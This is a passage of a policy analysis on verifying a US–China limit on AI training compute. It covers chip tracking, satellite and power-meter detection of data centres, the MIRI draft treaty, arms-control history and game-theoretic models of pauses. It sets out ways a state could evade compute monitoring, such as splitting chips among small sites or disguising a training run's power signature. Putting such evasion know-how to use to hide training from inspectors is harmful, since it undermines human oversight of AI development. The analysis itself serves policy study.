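Chips could also report their location, which would avoid many of the visits. Each chip would answer timed messages from servers in known places and sign its replies with a secret digital key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within four milliseconds must come from less than 600 kilometres away. Anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

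A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. TechRadar reports that the United States has added restrictions on Chinese organisations renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need records of cloud companies' customers, and cooperation from the other countries where those companies have data centres.

### Searching for undeclared sites

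Satellites are the obvious way to search another country for data centres, because using them doesn't require that country's permission. Analysts can recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, which depends on the centre's size.

| Chips at the site | What is visible from outside | Prospects if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly detectable |
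| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to find |

The figure of 10,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate would use about 10 MW, comes from a single open study. Its software recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all four that used less. The sample was small and consisted of known data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them from satellites. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government that was cheating would try harder to hide its data centres.

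Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily notice a constant load of 10 MW, but somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run day and night. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW. The records also belong to the power companies, so American inspectors could see them only if China handed them over, and China could alter them first.

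Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a cheat could hide an undeclared site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They admit that researchers have hardly studied concealment.

A cheat could also divide the chips between several sites. For example, it could split 160,000 chips between 32 sites of 5,000, each drawing 7 MW, which is below the level detectable in the satellite study. But it would then have 32 sites to hide. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered during the run, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 81 per cent. Training across distant sites may also be slower.

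Whistleblowers are the other way to find a hidden site. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one person tells within a year is 63 per cent if 500 people know, and less than 10 per cent if 50 do. Building and running a site with 160,000 chips would involve far more people than running a container with 100, so whistleblowers, too, are more likely to expose large violations.

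Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution, because other governments had no firm evidence of it for 14 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. A scientist who reports a secret project in an authoritarian country takes a much bigger risk than one in a democracy, so the United States and China would probably not benefit equally from whistleblowers.

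### Checking what declared chips are doing

At declared sites, inspectors could use compute accounting. The data centre's operator declares which jobs its chips have run, inspectors check the declarations, and both sides work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of these, the remainder is about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is far too little for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but enough for 15 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

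To check that a declared training run took place, inspectors can repeat part of it. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors choose a random stretch between two consecutive copies, rerun it from the first copy with the declared code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the second. They need a computer cluster that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A developer might also be able to forge a training history that passes the test, so inspectors would need further tests for forgeries. This method also can't detect undeclared training runs.

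A power meter might be able to detect training. Chips in a training run calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that chips answering users' questions don't share. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this rhythm. Small delays make the rhythm drift, so the method traces the most likely path of its frequency over time, a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

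In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without it. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight disguises. The only effective one was to vary the amount of work enormously from one cycle to the next. This hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, models trained with this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality.

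A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day gives a compliant data centre about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the days are independent. Inspectors would need a way to clear these alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and in serious cases asking the site to pause its chips temporarily.

The rhythm the meter detects also doesn't prove a violation. Other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger the meter, and a data centre under a cap may be legally training a smaller model. The rhythm doesn't show how long the run will continue or whether it began somewhere else. The method is therefore most useful at a site whose owner has promised to do no training at all. The power data in the main tests came from a mathematical model because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre.

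Other researchers have measured real chips, but on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including some made while training was hidden among other declared work. Kimpson and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which a probe on the power cables distinguished training from other work 97 per cent of the time. In another study, using readings from the chip itself, accuracy was 98.2 per cent under normal conditions but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest jobs when these were disguised. Tests without a determined cheat are therefore a poor guide to how a method would perform under an agreement.

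Network taps would give inspectors more detail than a power meter. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one type of secure add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Work published in 2026 still addresses the problem piecemeal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. The paper concentrates on traffic from customers using a finished model, and leaves others to repeat the recorded work on a separate cluster, judge whether the work was legal, and make sure the building has no hidden transmitters.

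It may be simpler to make large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group and very slow connections to chips outside it. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A group of 128 chips would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴.

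Chips could also keep their own records. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved basic software, which could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing it to each other. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and AISI has used existing versions in a trial with Anthropic.

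Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies, and a state that holds the chips could also attack them physically. Each government would also have to trust chips made by companies that its rival could influence. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each costs $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion, although governments could save much of that by waiting for old chips to wear out.

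| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Could start now | They cover only declared sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Could start now or already in use | They may fail if few people know |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to equipment | Small groups can still do small runs |
| Power meters | Simulations and tests on single chips | They can't distinguish legal training from illegal |
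| Repeating part of a run | Partly developed | It needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Network taps | In design | They need vetting, and work only at known sites |
| Records kept by chips | Some features exist | Insecure chips may need replacing |

The methods governments could use now require access to buildings and people, while most less intrusive methods still need years of work.

### The MIRI draft and a duty to declare

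The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and additional training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Scher and colleagues describe these limits as guesses, and set them very low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

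The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the practical speed used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a legal unmonitored site is too slow to be very dangerous. The rule does not stop a government from hiding 100 chips in a container, and those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months.

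At monitored sites, inspectors would review all the code and data for each run above 10²² FLOP and check that the code used only methods from an approved list. They could ask for copies of the model during training, but could not take data or storage devices away.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because progress in algorithms would otherwise weaken the compute limit. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people can work out an idea without a large building or a special supply of chips. Inspectors would find evidence only if someone talked or used the idea in a monitored training run.

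Gathering chips in monitored facilities makes secret cheating harder but does not prevent a government from expelling the inspectors. A site with 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A real run would take longer, because a small model can't use that many chips efficiently, but the other government might still have only days to respond. The same site would need 145 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry about a quick breakout and say that dismantling the chips and the factories could stretch the time needed to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. They rely on other countries being willing to respond quickly.

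An agreement could require much less. In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Daley considers requiring each country to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would be meant to reduce surprise, and both countries could keep building more powerful systems.

| | MIRI draft | Duty to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Large runs | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if declared and monitored |
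| Chips | Gathered in monitored facilities | Listed in an inventory, with records of use |
| Inspectors | Present at the site, with power to refuse a run | A joint body checks records and asks for access if something looks wrong |
| Research | Some methods forbidden | No restrictions |
| What a cheat gains | A model the rival may not build | Secrecy about a run it could have declared |

A state that hides a run under the lighter agreement gains less, so a lower detection probability may be enough to deter it. The agreement also avoids the failure that worries governments most, in which one side races ahead while the other holds back, because it requires neither side to hold back. But it does not prevent either side from training a dangerous model, and a leading country that hopes for a decisive advantage has little reason to warn its rival. Daley accepts this and assumes that neither side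 expects a small lead to last.

Even the lighter agreement would go well beyond current practice. In September the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet operating.

### What inspectors would learn

The most valuable things in an AI data centre are easy to copy. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes, so a thief could carry it out on a small storage drive. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their proposal.

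Limiting what leaves the inspection site protects weights quite well. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster that takes in large amounts of data but releases only short answers, such as a statement that a run was legal. If inspectors could take away one kilobyte a day, copying those 200 gigabytes would take more than 500,000 years. Commercial methods are much harder to protect this way, since an inspector who reads the code may remember an important trick or be able to describe it in a few sentences. The MIRI draft's ban on removing data would do little to stop that. Having software examine the code would be safer, but both sides would first have to agree on what it should look for.

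Another problem is that a data centre may run permitted military and intelligence jobs on the same chips as commercial ones. A rival could study its records to learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites matter most in a war. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun does not expect the two countries to be open with each other soon about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities, because these are so sensitive.

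Governments might want to exempt military sites from inspection, and whether they could do so safely depends on the cap. An exempt site with 1,000 chips would take 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the exemption would pose little risk under a cap that high. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could complete a forbidden run every month.

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. If the parties limit monitoring to protect their secrets, they will have more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more monitoring, which would expose more secrets. Better AI adds to the problem because software that finds forbidden runs in the data can also reveal details such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival can also keep the data and study them again later with a more capable system.

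For example, a power meter recording that reveals training may also reveal something about how the developer does it. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of a training run's power use depends on the size of the model, how the developer divides the work, and the hardware. The developer can't protect these details by handing over only hourly averages, because the method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

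Cryptography can help inspectors check a developer's records without seeing all of them. The developer first gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of the records. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents, but records altered later would no longer match it. Inspectors can then ask to check a few parts chosen at random. The developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove, for example, that the recorded run stayed below the cap, without revealing anything else about the run.

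These methods prove statements about the records, but they don't prove that the records are complete. They can't detect a job that a chip never recorded, so inspectors would still need physical measurements or secure chips at declared sites. Cryptography doesn't help find hidden sites. The number and timing of the proofs can also reveal when a laboratory is busy. The developer could avoid that by sending a single yes-or-no answer on a fixed date each month, whether or not it had trained anything, but a month may be too long to wait if the forbidden run takes only a few days.

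A sealed device at the site could analyse the power meter's detailed readings, report only whether it had found undeclared training, and then delete the readings. This is an information barrier like the ones designed for nuclear warheads, and the two governments would have the same difficulty trusting it. Daley calls it a conjecture that monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the opponent is a state, and that description seems right for now. But the feedback Daley describes is weaker for some methods. A register of chips and random checks of serial numbers reveal much less than a record of what the chips are doing, and they help with the hardest task, limiting the number of chips available for a hidden site.

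### Where detection is credible

The judgements below assume that inspectors can visit declared sites, that the parties track new chips from the factory, and that both countries' intelligence agencies keep looking for hidden sites. The last column ignores the efficiency lost when a small run uses too many chips.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chance of finding it at a hidden site | Time needed at a declared site with 100,000 chips |
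|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Poor. The site can be as small as a container | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Low without an informant | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | Fair for a 90-day run, but uncertain if the cheat takes a year or conceals the site well | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Good for a 90-day run with 160,000 chips, less certain for a year-long run with 40,000 | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ | Good, since even a year-long run needs almost 80,000 chips | 290 days |

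For runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, a government would have to rely on informants or on a register that covered almost all of its rival's chips. No such register exists, and about a million chips may be untraceable, roughly a thousand times as many as a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. Verification would become easier if the parties tracked every new chip for several years, because the hidden chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

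At 10²⁶ FLOP, the result of the test depends mostly on how patient and careful the cheat is. At about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and above, a quick run needs enough chips, power and people that a government could reasonably expect to detect it. If the run took place openly at a declared site, the government would also have months to respond. A cap that inspectors could check with some confidence would therefore be about 500 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model.

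## Keeping a limit meaningful as technology changes

Even a cap that inspectors can check may stop restraining anyone after a few years, because governments that still want an advantage put their money and engineers into whatever the treaty does not limit. This happened after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and again after SALT I.

### From battleships to cruisers

In February 1922 five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these ceilings on total tonnage:

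| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | None | None | None | None | None |

The treaty also stopped nearly all building of capital ships for ten years and limited each new one to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It limited cruisers and smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but a navy could build as many of them as it could afford.

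The delegates knew about this gap. In *Peace and Disarmament*, Fanning (1994) describes how France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then refused to limit its cruisers and destroyers, which were its main defence against submarines.

Before the treaty, cruisers usually displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. Afterwards, navies designed them to the maximum the treaty allowed, and the "treaty cruiser" became the main subject of dispute in naval arms control. During a 1927 conference in Geneva, Time reported that limiting the size of cruisers but not their number had produced a new type of "super-cruiser".

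The treaty probably sped up a change that had already begun. In 1920, American naval planners had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons because they needed ships that could cross the Pacific with few bases on the way. They had also seen Britain's wartime Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons. The treaty's maximum gave every navy the same size to aim for.

Closing the gap took eight years. The Geneva conference failed, but in 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of cruisers. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 of light ones. Britain, which wanted many ships to patrol its empire, got 146,800 and 192,200. Japan got 108,400 and 100,450. The limits didn't last long. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its delegates walked out of a further conference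 in January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

A limit can still be worth having if some of the competition moves elsewhere. The naval powers saved a good deal of money because the race in capital ships stopped for well over a decade, and a treaty cruiser had less than a third of the tonnage of the largest battleship allowed.

### From launchers to warheads

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, allowing the United States 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. The freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries were developing multiple independently targetable warheads, which separate from a single missile in flight and strike different places.

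The United States put three of these warheads on each of 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine-based Poseidons. These 1,046 launchers could strike roughly 6,600 targets without violating the freeze. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with missiles such as the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads.

Negotiators discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. The United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such missiles, proposed a ban on production that left it free to test. The 1979 SALT II treaty set a limit of 1,200 such missiles on each side, but the United States never ratified it.

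Countries responded to the naval treaty by shifting effort from one kind of ship to another, and to SALT I by working to get more out of each launcher it counted. Developers could respond to a cap on training compute in either way, but the second is the more immediate problem because they keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

### What a compute cap leaves free

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀/gᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and also gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days at the speed an H100 achieves in practice.

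| Years from now | FLOP if efficiency triples yearly | Chips | FLOP if it rises sixfold yearly | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 |

A fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore loosens in two ways. If training efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap in three years will achieve what would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. By then, a government will also need only a small building to secretly train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and satellites would probably miss it.

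The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues use in their case for restricting research. It is an average for language models over about a decade, and it is very uncertain. The paper's 95 per cent interval runs from the required compute halving every 14 months to halving every 5 months, or from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years, the capability in the table could take anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sixfold case is slightly above the paper's interval, but the estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may miss gains from newer methods that train them to reason.

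Efficiency gains can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Negotiators could plan for a steady threefold gain each year, but a jump like that might come with little warning.

The trend might not continue under a cap, because developers try ideas in small runs and confirm the promising ones in large runs, and a cap would rule out the largest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, still expects better algorithms and training data to bring further improvement, even if the cap is below the compute developers commonly use.

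Another gap is further training of existing models. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to each run separately, a developer can train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then give it nine more runs of that size. Each run is below the cap, but the total is 9 × 10²⁶. A rule that counts all the training a model has received would close this gap, although inspectors would need to know the model's full history. Even then, a developer could train a new model on answers written by a more capable one. The new model would pick up some of the older model's abilities, but its total would not include the compute used to train the older model.

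Developers can also spend more computation when a model is used. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each fragment of text it produces. A 500-fragment answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. A hundred attempts at a hard problem, each with 100,000 fragments of working, take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 20,000 times as much. None of this computation counts towards a cap on training. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series models, which are built to work through problems at length before answering, as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on training compute. They accept that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more invasive monitoring than their agreement provides.

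### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries shows how negotiators can deal with several changing quantities at once. American negotiators defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. They estimated that breakout time before the agreement was two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

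Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. The agreement left Iran 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so together they would need about a year to produce that quantity. Iran could have done it faster by starting from uranium it had already partly enriched, so the agreement cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

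Limiting the number of centrifuges would not have been enough by itself. Iran was developing the IR-6, a centrifuge that does roughly six times as much work as the old type, and 5,060 of them could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about two months. The agreement therefore also restricted newer types, but only for a limited period. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero in the agreement's later years, once Iran had advanced centrifuges.

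The agreement broke down long before then. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran would have needed longer to build a usable weapon, and the calculation did not include secret enrichment plants.

For AI, the matching quantities are the number and speed of the chips and the number of FLOP a dangerous model requires. The declared site in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips, would need 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose training efficiency triples and the site's computing power quadruples every year. The time needed to reach the same capability then falls by a factor of twelve a year, to 12 days after one year and about one day after two. In practice it wouldn't fall quite that fast, because some training steps have to be done in sequence. But the other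 government can respond only in the time left after it notices the breakout, and governments have often taken years to correct violations they knew about.

### How long a pause could last

In November, the economist Li Gan published *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which combines a shrinking window of this kind with the cost of monitoring. The paper considers a complete pause in frontier AI development by a leading country and a follower. This pause is stricter than a compute cap because it also stops research to make models more capable.

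The follower normally advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower catches up in

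T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap a month, and diffusion is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. The follower then catches up in ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, which is twice the original lead. Gan's full model allows research to speed up as AI improves, but keeps the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time.

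During the pause, neither country becomes more capable, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore takes less time to catch up. If it starts after 24 months, it needs only 5.74 months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

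The next step is a game in which both countries rank the outcomes in the same order as in the arms-race table in the first section. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other pauses, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a secret advance, and let w be the window, in months, within which the other country can still respond. Gan starts the window when the cheating starts, so detection has to happen inside it. The chance that cheating escapes notice throughout the window is e^(−mw). A cheat that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival goes back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay if

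3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. This is the deterrence bound.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and a country will accept it only if that cost is no more than its gain from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 (the participation bound). Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

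| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the model supports cooperation. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date substantially.

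| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion | Never possible |

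Matched safety research lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. The 31.8-month date differs from the others because it marks when the game stops applying, not when cheaper monitoring fails. The pause in the example ends after 36 months, and at month 31.8 a cheat would need all the remaining time to catch up. After that, the planned restart would come first.

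Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates are therefore much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those the scenario implies, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a less dangerous version of the scenario, cooperation ends almost immediately.

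The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

Even when the deterrence bound holds, a country that cheated would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection in time. The 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive on the assumed payoffs, but few governments would find it reassuring. To cut the chance of escape to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

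The model's most important omission is the harm to a country's security when monitoring exposes its secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If those secrets were worth as much to each country as the inspections cost, the total cost would double, which in Gan's example makes the agreement impossible from the start. The model also leaves out false alarms.

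The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a party that cheats can move faster later in the pause, so monitoring that was good enough in the first year may not be in the third. If the cap left research unrestricted, better algorithms would further shorten the time available to detect cheating.

### Slowing the clock

Limits on chips and on research both lengthen breakout time. The table covers the same declared site as before, which needs 145 days today, under the same assumption that efficiency triples and computing power quadruples each year.

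| What the parties freeze | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 days | 1 day |
| Computing power | 48 days | 16 days |
| Algorithms | 36 days | 9 days |
| Both | 145 days | 145 days |

A cap on chip stocks would have to count total computing power instead of the number of chips, because newer chips are faster, just as newer centrifuges were. It would also have to cover chip factories. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) concludes from the Washington treaty that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly.

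The main drawback of limiting chips is economic, since the chips that train models also run them for customers. The United States and China would also have to agree on a ratio of chips. A freeze at current levels would lock in a large American lead, and China might resent it as Japan resented its smaller share of battleships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. But an equal ceiling would require the United States to give up chips or let China catch up.

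Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea", but argue that without them ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. A good home computer might do 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then in about ten years such a machine could take a year to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. Monitoring data centres would then achieve very little.

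Research restrictions are hard to verify, and Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse powers such as the ability to track researchers. The restrictions might also need to cover other approaches to AI that use far less computation, and a broad ban could block useful work as well as dangerous work.

Lowering compute thresholds over time avoids the need to police ideas. Baker suggests updating them so that they still cover high-risk development as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years to hold capability steady. That lower cap would restrict many more companies and universities, and violations would be much easier to hide. Even a cap of 5 × 10²⁶, which inspectors might check with some confidence today, would have to fall below 10²⁵ in less than four years.

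The parties would also have to agree on how fast the cap should fall. If they lowered it threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold, the cap would still allow eight times as much capability after three years, measured in today's compute. To set the right rate, they would need to know about the best algorithms, which companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

Scheduled reviews let the parties correct such mistakes. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". Eight years was reasonable for ships that took years to build, but if the efficiency of AI training tripled every year, it would improve 6,561-fold in that time. An AI agreement would probably need a review at least once a year.

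Finke treats reviews mainly as a way to decide when a cap can safely be relaxed. The proposed agreement would end after five years unless the parties had accepted conditions for the next stage, drawn up by a new organisation, though they could extend it by two years. However, companies can prepare for a fixed end date by buying chips or lobbying against renewal. Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might be catching up and the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct.

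More frequent reviews also give each government more chances to block a change or demand a concession. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing controls for everyone, but the United States and China would each insist on a veto over changes to a compute limit. If the old threshold stays in force when they disagree, the limit weakens every year, and the government that wants it weaker only has to veto any change. The agreement could instead lower the threshold automatically unless both governments vote to stop it. That would give the advantage to the government that wants a strict limit, but the other might decide to leave.

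## Checking what each government gains from a limit

A limit that passes the defence and detection tests can still fail, because a government will sign it and stay in it only if it expects to do at least as well under the limit as in a race.

### Why the leader or the follower may refuse

Suppose winning a race to advanced AI is worth 10 to a government and losing is worth nothing. The race could also end in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. An agreement avoids the catastrophe and lets the two governments divide the 10 through the level of the cap, the number of chips each may own, or concessions on trade. Each government signs only if its share is worth at least as much as it expects to gain from racing.

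| American estimate of an American win | Chinese estimate of a Chinese win | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 7.2 | 1.8 | Yes, if the US gets 7.2 to 8.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 | No |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 5.6 | 3.5 | Yes, if the US gets 5.6 to 6.5 |

In the first row the two governments agree on the odds, so a deal is possible, but China gets less than 3 out of 10. In the second row they disagree about who would win, and their minimum demands add up to 11.7, more than the 10 available. Better inspections wouldn't help, because neither government is refusing out of fear that the other will cheat. Given these beliefs about who would win, a deal is possible only if both governments put the chance of catastrophe at about 23 per cent or more.

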